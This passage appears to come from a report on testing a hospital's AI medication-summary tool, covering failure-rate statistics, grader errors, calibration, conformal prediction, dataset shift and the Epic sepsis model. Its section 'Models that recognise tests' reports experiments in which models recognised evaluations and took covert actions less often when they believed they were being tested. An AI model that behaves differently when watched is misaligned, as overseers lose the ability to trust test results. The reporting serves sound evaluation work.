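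Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety components that don't use machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for judging a track record. If a development process has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes out of eight, and the new project must really be like the old ones. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the method applies to machine learning at all, because engineers don't understand a learned model well enough to have the necessary confidence beforehand. The hospital could make a better case for its conventional program that checks summaries against the pharmacy's list.

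An organisation with a sound case for its earlier confidence can also build up its claim in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an aircraft system that needs a billion hours of safe operation over its lifetime but only about 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are flying. With the tenfold gain they attribute to prior assurance, 10,000 hours of testing would cover that year, and the first year's experience would then support a claim about the next. The hospital might similarly begin with one ward. Strigini, however, concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on confidence before it.

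### Which test cases count

Even a large number of trials gives a poor estimate of the failure rate if the test cases don't resemble those in use. Suppose long records make up 20% of admissions but only 5% of the test set, because the team preferred records that were quick to grade. If the tool omits an anticoagulant from 0.8% of long records and 0.02% of short ones, the expected omission rate is about 0.06% in the test but about 0.18% in use. The hospital should draw records at random from recent emergency admissions and keep the untidy ones. The result can also become out of date if the patients or the model version change.

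A random sample can be limited to the records where the failure could occur. If one patient in ten takes an anticoagulant, a limit of one omitted anticoagulant in 500 summaries is equivalent to one in 50 among those patients, so 150 trials on their records without an omission are enough. The hospital then has to identify those patients reliably. If it uses the pharmacy's list, it will miss patients whose anticoagulant appears only in a letter from another hospital, and the tool may do worst on those records.

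The cases must also be independent. Suppose a supplier takes 300 real records, makes ten variations of each and reports 3,000 clean trials. If the tool handles one variation of a record correctly, it will probably handle the others too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 cases give about as much information as 545 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

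This correction is only approximate when no failures occur, and the hospital would have trouble choosing ρ because such results contain no information about whether failures come in groups. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can matter a lot. The cautious choice is to count only the 300 original records and claim a limit of 1%. Repeated runs on one record don't add independent cases either, though they are useful for studying variation between runs.

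Finally, the system must not have seen the answers. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the written descriptions of software bugs and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public benchmark, and 53% on bugs from projects outside it. The gap may have other causes, but it suggests that models had memorised some of the benchmark. Models are less likely to have memorised a hospital's private records, unless the supplier has trained on them. Hospital staff can create the same problem by rewriting the prompt until the tool gets every test record right. They need one set of records for improving the tool and another that they don't open until the final test.

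### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that computers had made very long tests practical. What a test could show therefore depended more than before on whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers could be trusted.

Answer keys can be very poor. Tau-bench tests AI agents on customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, and reviewers found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. If correct behaviour were marked wrong in all 24, a flawless agent would score 52%. Other faults could give an agent credit for a mistake. Dropping the 24 faulty tasks leaves 26, and even a perfect score on those shows only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

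At the hospital, pharmacists might write the answer key by listing each patient's drugs from the full record. When the tool and the key disagree, a second pharmacist can go back to the record and decide which is right. The worse case is when both omit the same drug, because nobody looks again and the test counts a success. If the checking misses a share s of the tool's real failures, the upper limit after a clean run becomes

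3 / [n(1 − s)]

With 1,500 trials and a quarter of failures missed, the hospital can claim a limit of one in 375, not one in 500.

The same correction applies when a language model does the grading. Rabanser and colleagues use one to decide whether agents have broken rules such as a ban on exposing personal data. The grader may share the tested model's biases. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Choosing a grader from another supplier therefore helps less than one might expect.

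The hospital can estimate s by giving the grader summaries it knows are faulty. Real omissions from earlier versions of the tool are best, since omissions staff create deliberately may be easier to notice. The hospital can also ask pharmacists to recheck a random sample of the summaries the grader passed. But if they recheck 300 and find nothing wrong, that sample alone can't support a limit below 1%, so any stronger claim depends on the estimate of s.

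### A test protocol

The hospital should set the rules for passing before it sees any results. Suppose it plans 1,500 trials, finds one omission, and decides to continue to 2,372 because one failure in that many trials would meet its limit. A tool whose failure rate is exactly at the limit can now pass in two ways, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension would raise that chance again.

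A sound procedure would be:

1. State the claim: which failure, in which population of records, below what rate and with what confidence.
2. Fix the sample size and the number of failures allowed, and calculate how often a tool of the quality the hospital hopes for would pass.
3. Draw the cases at random from real use and keep them from anyone who can change the tool. Where several cases come from one source, count the sources.
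4. Check the answer key, measure how many failures the graders miss, and correct the limit accordingly.
5. Stop at the planned number. If anyone changes the tool after a failure, test the new version on fresh cases.
6. Report the upper limit with the number of trials and failures. After 1,500 clean trials and a check that graders miss almost nothing, the result is "fewer than one omission in 500, with 95% confidence", not "100% accurate".

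## Whether the model's confidence shows when it is wrong

A failure rate describes the hospital's summaries as a group. If one in 500 omits an anticoagulant, the doctor would have to read all 500 records to find out which. She could read far fewer if each summary came with a confidence score that was low whenever something was missing. The hospital would then have to test the score as carefully as the summaries.

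Suppose the tool estimates the probability that each summary lists every current drug correctly. It has to score the whole summary rather than each entry, because an omitted drug has no entry to score.

### Calibration and discrimination

With a calibrated score, about 90% of the summaries given a confidence of 90% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score departs from this. The tester sorts N graded outputs into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it (n_b):

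ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Discrimination is the score's ability to rank right outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong output)

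A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better. The table compares three imaginary tools, each of which gets 950 of 1,000 summaries right.

| Tool | Confidence scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
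|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all 1,000 (950 right) | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| B | 99% on 900 (891 right), 59% on 100 (59 right) | 0 | 0.033 | 0.88 |
| C | 80% on the same 900, 20% on the same 100 | 0.21 | 0.081 | 0.88 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every summary the same score, so the doctor can't use the scores to choose which ones to check. If she has time to check 100, she will find about five of the 50 wrong ones. With B, she can check the 100 summaries with low scores and find 41. C has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but she would find the same 41 by checking its low-scored summaries. The hospital can also grade some summaries and use the results to correct C's scores, replacing 80% with 99% and 20% with 59%. Relabelling A's scores in this way would still leave them all the same.

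Real models sometimes behave like A. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and its AUROC was 0.52. That model is now old, but the example shows why a hospital shouldn't accept a supplier's calibration figure without also seeing a measure of discrimination.

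### Deciding which outputs to accept

The simplest use of a confidence score is abstention. The hospital sets a threshold, the tool shows the doctor only the summaries that reach it, and for the others she reads the record herself. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of summaries accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted summaries that are wrong. To find a suitable threshold, the hospital grades a sample, calculates both numbers at each possible threshold, and plots risk against coverage. With 1,000 graded summaries, the points might be:

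| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 18 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 3 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |

The first 100 summaries withheld contain 32 of the 50 errors, and the next 100 contain 10. Below 60% coverage the curve is flat, because the remaining errors have scores as high as those of the correct summaries. At a threshold of 0.85, the doctor reads 200 records herself, 158 of which the tool had summarised correctly.

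These percentages are estimates. Eight errors among 800 accepted summaries is an observed rate of 1%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.8%. The hospital also has to count errors on fresh records, because a threshold chosen for doing well on one sample will usually do a little worse on the next.

The costs of errors and reviews determine the right threshold. With the figures used earlier for skipping human review, a doctor should review every summary whose chance of omitting an anticoagulant exceeds 0.001. The hospital would therefore need a score that can distinguish 99.9% from 99.5%. A low average ECE is almost no evidence that a score can do this, and checking it would take thousands of high-confidence summaries.

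### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and makes the set large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the tool has to identify which anticoagulant a patient takes, if any, and gives each option on a fixed list a probability. The "split" version of the method works as follows:

1. Hold out n records with known answers that nobody used to train or adjust the tool.
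2. Score the tool's error on each record, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right option.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate a, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. With n = 999 and a = 0.1, this is the 900th.
4. For each new record, keep every option whose score is no higher than that cut-off.

If the 900th score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a clear record, the set might contain only "warfarin", and for a confusing one it might contain both "warfarin" and "none".

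If the new record is like the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900. The set therefore contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This is true however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce large sets that don't help the doctor much.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If long records make up 20% of admissions, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of short records and only 70% of long ones. The hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for long records if it has enough of them. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with one option, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to act on. If half the sets have one option and all the misses fall among them, 20% of those confident answers are wrong. The guarantee is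 also an average over possible choices of held-out records. With 999 of them, the share of sets that contain the right answer is usually between 88% and 92% for the resulting cut-off.

The method also assumes that new cases resemble the held-out cases, which may not hold after a change of model, record layout or patient population. Small error rates require many held-out cases. If a = 0.002 and there are fewer than 499 of them, the required rank is higher than n, so every set has to include every option.

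Related methods let the user choose an error rate to stay below. Tan describes one by Geifman and El-Yaniv from 2017, which finds the threshold with the highest coverage that keeps selective risk below a target with a stated probability. A later method, Learn then Test, extends this to other kinds of risk. These methods must account for the number of thresholds tested. Suppose the hospital wants at most 2% of accepted summaries to be wrong, with 95% confidence. A threshold with eight errors in 800 accepted summaries would pass if the hospital had chosen it beforehand. If the hospital tries all five thresholds in the table, it can test each at 99% confidence to keep the overall chance of approving a threshold that misses the target to at most 5%. Only the threshold with 600 accepted summaries then passes, because the one with 800 has too many errors and the one with 400 has too small a sample.

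Free text is harder, because nobody can list every possible summary. One adaptation splits a text into separate claims, scores each, and deletes enough of the doubtful ones that the remaining text is free of errors in, say, 90% of cases. This guards against invented drugs but would make omissions more common. A hospital worried about summaries that omit anticoagulants could instead score every drug mentioned in the record and list all but those with very low scores. It would set the cut-off on held-out records so that the tool misses no more than a tolerable share of current drugs. Doctors would then see more discontinued drugs in the summaries, and someone would still have to grade the held-out records by hand.

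### Where the score comes from

All these methods need a confidence score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) benchmarks 27 ways to get one from a language model in medical consultations, and sorts them into those that use token probabilities, those that use agreement between repeated answers, and those that use the model's stated confidence.

The model calculates a probability for each token, or fragment of text, that it might produce next. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is a natural confidence score. Token probabilities work less well for a summary, because the probability is split between wordings such as "takes warfarin daily" and "on daily warfarin", and each looks less certain than the fact they both express. Testers can avoid this with a method called P(True), in which they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the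 probability of the word "True". Some commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities.

An evaluator can obtain a model's stated confidence without such access by prompting it for a number from 0 to 100. The model generates that number in the same way as any other text.

A third approach is to run the model several times and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this for free text by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

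H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

The entropy, H, of a model's repeated answers to a question is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of bias in medical question answering, draws ten answers to each four-option question and takes 1 − H/ln 4 as the confidence. If eight answers choose one option and two other options get one answer each, this gives 0.54, whereas the share of answers choosing the most common option is 0.80. Neither number can be treated as a probability of being right until someone has compared it with graded answers.

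Comparing a model's repeated answers can't reveal an error that it makes every time. If a certain record layout causes it to overlook a patient's anticoagulant on all ten runs, the answers will agree despite the error. Ten runs also take ten times as much computation as one, and for free text another model usually has to judge which answers mean the same thing.

Researchers disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third that favoured agreement. It also finds that the ranking of methods can change with the way researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same. The hospital should therefore compare methods on its own records.

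### Measurements on medical and other expert tasks

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested models' stated confidence on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
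| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by specialty than between the better models. The average expected calibration error (ECE) across models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

Some of this error is noise, because Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each specialty. With only 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.024, or more if its scores fell into several bins. They also interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten, which doesn't follow. A model that gives 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time also has an ECE of 0.10, but it is underconfident.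 A supplement to their article plots confidence separately for right and wrong answers, but they give no AUROC or similar measure of how well low confidence identified the wrong ones.

Studies of ranking have had less encouraging results. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, neither ChatGPT-5's nor Gemini 2.5's confidence correlated significantly with accuracy, and both correlations were slightly negative. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on one of their two benchmarks.

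Asking a model the same question repeatedly may give a better measure of its confidence, but not for every model. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared stated confidence, averaged over 20 runs, with the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Using this share instead of stated confidence reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.216 to 0.168 for Gemini 3 Pro but raised it from 0.284 to 0.304 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely in both comparisons. A score that weighted the answers had a lower ECE than either measure for both models, at 0.122 for Gemini and 0.192 for Claude. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, which studied older models, found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence for every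 model, but for the best of them, GPT-4o, the Brier score only improved from 0.10 to 0.09.

A comparison of two newer models shows why one measure is not enough. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 diagnosed diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. Since the Brier score squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, an average gap of 0.25 adds at least about 0.06 to it. More than half of Claude's score therefore came from miscalibration, which relabelling could largely remove, while Gemini's score would improve much less.

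The task closest to the hospital's is extracting data from research papers. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* reports Brier scores for this task of 0.064 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.086 for GPT-5.2 and 0.112 for GPT-5 mini. The order mostly follows the models' accuracy, so the difference may come much more from how often they were right than from how well their confidence scores marked their errors. Imaginary tool A's confidence scores are useless for choosing what to check, but its Brier score is 0.048 because it is right 95% of the time.

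### Why models guess

Why would a model give an answer when its chance of being right is low? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame two stages of development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. They prove that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × recognition error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

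Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to wrong responses, and δ measures miscalibration of the model's text probabilities. Both are small for facts such as birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so a model that can't recognise the right date will often produce a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% wrong.

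Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will therefore favour those that guess.

The version of the argument published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But it answered 76.8% wrongly, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions.

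Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. Abstaining scores t points, a right answer one and a wrong answer zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. This is equivalent to giving zero for abstaining and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is three points when t is 0.75. They tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a system that always abstains. Given the hospital's costs, t would be 0.999.

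*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) questions how much incentives can explain. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so rewards change the style of its output but cannot give it a real alternative to guessing. This seems too strong, because "I don't know" is also text, and users need the model to say it when its answer would otherwise be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of one model, Qwen 80B, predicted both its errors and its abstentions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

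Other replies accept that incentives play a role but point to a gap in the evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both incentives and lack of knowledge as causes but do not separate them experimentally. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule rewards accurate confidence but does not produce it.

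Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether smaller open models follow a stated abstention rule. With the threshold t at 0.75, telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than to the threshold. They barely used the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was right. Larger models may do better, as the four in the *Nature* study did, but a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model is abstaining on the right cases.

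The hospital would do better to leave the threshold out of the prompt and apply it in ordinary software to a score calibrated on graded records. Moon tried this with P(True). The score clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when he calibrated and tested it on the same questions, but it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75 when he calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another.

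## Whether test results hold in new conditions and after updates

Moon's confidence score did well on the questions he had used to calibrate it and worse on others. The hospital's failure rate might not hold in new conditions either, because its 1,500 clean trials tested one version of the tool on last year's emergency admissions, and doctors will use it on next year's, perhaps in a newer version.

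### Three ways conditions can change

The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, if the hospital buys new records software, the same drugs will appear in a layout the tool has never processed.

The frequency of the outcome can also change, which is called prevalence shift. Suppose the hospital opens a heart unit, and the share of emergency patients who take an anticoagulant rises from 10% to 30%. If the tool omits the drug for one in 50 of these patients, omissions rise from one summary in 500 to about one in 167, although the tool is no worse than before. Alarms become less reliable when the outcome gets rarer. If a detector flags 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, half of its alarms are correct when 10% of patients have the disease, but only about 8% are correct when 1% have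 it.

Concept drift occurs when the correct output for the same input changes. A prescription with no end date may once have meant only that nobody had updated the entry. If the hospital then requires doctors to record an end date for every discontinued prescription, an identical entry will mean that the patient still takes the drug. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives another example: fewer patients with the same measurements deteriorate where staff intervene earlier.

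The hospital needs to know whether prevalence or the scanner has changed, because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, explain that rescaling a model's outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence. The same correction can badly damage calibration if the cause is a new scanner. Both changes can affect the outputs in similar ways, so someone has to look at the inputs as well.

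### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells records software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

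*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had given most of those patients timely antibiotics. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of the sepsis cases, whom doctors had not treated in time.

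Epic replied that such a low threshold would inevitably produce more false alarms, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. But Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher threshold would have missed more cases. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUROC.

The more important disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Wong's team used clinical criteria instead.

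Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan to measure how a model's accuracy depends on when its scores are taken. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its accuracy could come partly from decisions doctors had already made. All three figures come from the same model at the same hospital. A buyer who saw 0.87 in a brochure and 0.62 in a local test might blame unusual local patients for a difference that came from which scores each test counted.

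Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems that had tuned it.

| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
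|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, but hospitals still couldn't copy each other's settings. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, probably far fewer. The figures also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the others would mean catching about 42% of the total.

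Because this study covers only four health systems, it is a weaker guide to performance in a fifth than the study's size suggests. If AUROCs vary between systems in roughly a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth system's AUROC is about 0.71 to 1, the maximum. Adding more systems to the study would narrow that interval, but adding more patients from the same four would hardly change it.

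The mix of patients alone can also change the AUROC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy for the model to rank below the patients who did. Across three standard definitions of sepsis, the overall AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

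### Declaring where the system may work

Engineers limit the problem by declaring the conditions in which they claim a system is safe, known as its operational design domain. For a self-driving car, these might be certain roads, speeds and weather. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that the safety claims no longer hold when the system leaves its domain, so it needs some way to detect that it has left.

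The hospital already wrote most of its declaration when it stated the context of use, which is adults admitted as emergencies who have electronic records. Ordinary software can check a patient's age, reject scanned pages and send the doctor to the full record if that record is longer than any the hospital tested. A condition such as "records of normal complexity" is of little use because no program can check it.

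A system can also fail inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a European sign that the images cover well. Checking whether the car is in Europe would not catch either failure on European signs.

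### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to recognise inputs unlike those the developers used for training or testing. The simplest ones flag any input for which the model's most likely answer has a low probability. They miss unfamiliar inputs that the model answers confidently, which are often the most dangerous. Others convert each input into a list of numbers that summarises its features, and measure how far it is from the nearest training examples. These detectors can miss a change that the features don't record, and they may flag a harmless one, such as a new hospital logo.

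Both approaches can also compare whole batches of inputs. In medical images, Roschewitz and colleagues found that comparing the model's outputs detected changes in prevalence better, while comparing image features detected new scanners better. With 250 mammogram examinations, the output comparison detected 25% of scanner changes, compared with at least 80% for almost all the feature comparisons. A batch test can show that a hospital's patients or equipment have changed, but not which patient's result is wrong.

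A third approach uses a monitor to check the system's behaviour against a rule, however familiar the input is. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector failed 31 times without any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. The result makes the monitor look better than it is, because the researchers judged the detector largely by the same rule that the monitor enforced.

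Testers usually score a detector by its AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or by the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. If that share is 5% and one record in 100 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in six will be right. The score also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose, since a detector that easily separates chest X-rays from photographs of cats may miss images from a new X-ray machine. Because the tool may still be right about an unfamiliar record, the hospital would learn more by measuring how many errors remain after it withholds the flagged cases, as it did with confidence scores.

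### What counts as new to a language model?

The developer of an X-ray classifier can inspect the training images to judge whether a new image is unlike them. A hospital using a language model can't measure how far a record is from the model's training text, because the supplier usually keeps that text secret. Even a record made entirely of familiar phrases may combine them in a way the model handles badly.

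Testers choose changes that are likely to matter in use, such as a move to a new site, and measure their effect on performance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on outside data. AUROC fell by at least 0.1 for nearly a quarter of the 86. These were image models, so the percentages may not apply to language models, but they are a good reason to doubt results from a single hospital.

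Records written after the model's training ended can't have been in its training data, and they mention new drugs and guidelines. Rare subgroups need their own samples, because a low average failure rate can hide a high one among, say, patients with kidney transplants. In an image-recognition contest described in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best skin-diagnosis algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on images that better reflected the variety of clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training images were particularly hard.

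Testers can also rewrite the inputs. They might reorder a patient's letters or replace brand names with generic ones, neither of which should change the model's list of drugs. Testers can compare the lists without an answer key. They should also make small edits that ought to change the list, such as deleting the nurse's note that a patient stopped a tablet. Rewritten records are good for finding weaknesses but add few independent trials to an estimate of the failure rate. They are also weak evidence of how the model would perform if an enemy rewrote documents to mislead it.

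### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell, or at least guess, that they are being tested, and behave differently as a result. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported experiments on models they had trained to avoid covert actions such as hiding information from users. The training made covert actions much rarer, but the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered that reasoning to strengthen the belief, and more common when they altered it to weaken the belief. In the same year, Anthropic reported that suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test made some kinds of misbehaviour more frequent in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

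These experiments concerned covert behaviour and other misconduct, so they don't show that a model summarises medication more carefully when it recognises a test. But they undermine an assumption behind every failure-rate calculation, that the system behaves in the test as it will in use. If the assumption is false, running 15,000 recognisable tests instead of 1,500 doesn't help, because the extra tests give a more precise measure of how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested. Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test is a partial remedy, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

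The hospital can best protect itself by removing the differences between testing and use. Invented patients with tidy histories and names like John Smith make a test easy to detect. Real records that arrive through the usual software at the usual times give a model far fewer clues that it is being tested.

### Release in stages

Hospitals can create those conditions by running the tool on live cases without showing anyone its output. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe this as the bridge between developing a medical AI system and using it on patients. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way. The software stored the model's scores every 15 minutes but never displayed them, so the model could not influence doctors' decisions or the outcomes that the researchers compared with its scores.

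The hospital produces about 55 summaries a day, so a silent run would provide 1,500 cases in just under a month, though the pharmacists' 500 hours of checking would take longer. The run can measure omissions, missing files and slow responses, but not what doctors will do with the summaries, because doctors don't see them during the run.

The next stage is limited use, perhaps on one ward during the day, with a pharmacist checking every prescription. If the ward produces five summaries a day, two months will yield only 300 cases. Even with no failures, 300 cases support an upper limit of only 1% on the failure rate, so this stage adds little to the estimate. It is useful for finding problems with the system around the model, such as doctors copying the list before it has finished loading. Before this stage begins, the hospital should decide which results would justify expanding use and which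 would require stopping it.

Hospitals can then extend use ward by ward, including nights and weekends, as long as doctors can still work without the tool. Once hospitals depend on a system, they can no longer run a silent test. In the four-system study of the second Epic model, the researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed sepsis alerts for patient care.

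### Monitoring with a sequential test

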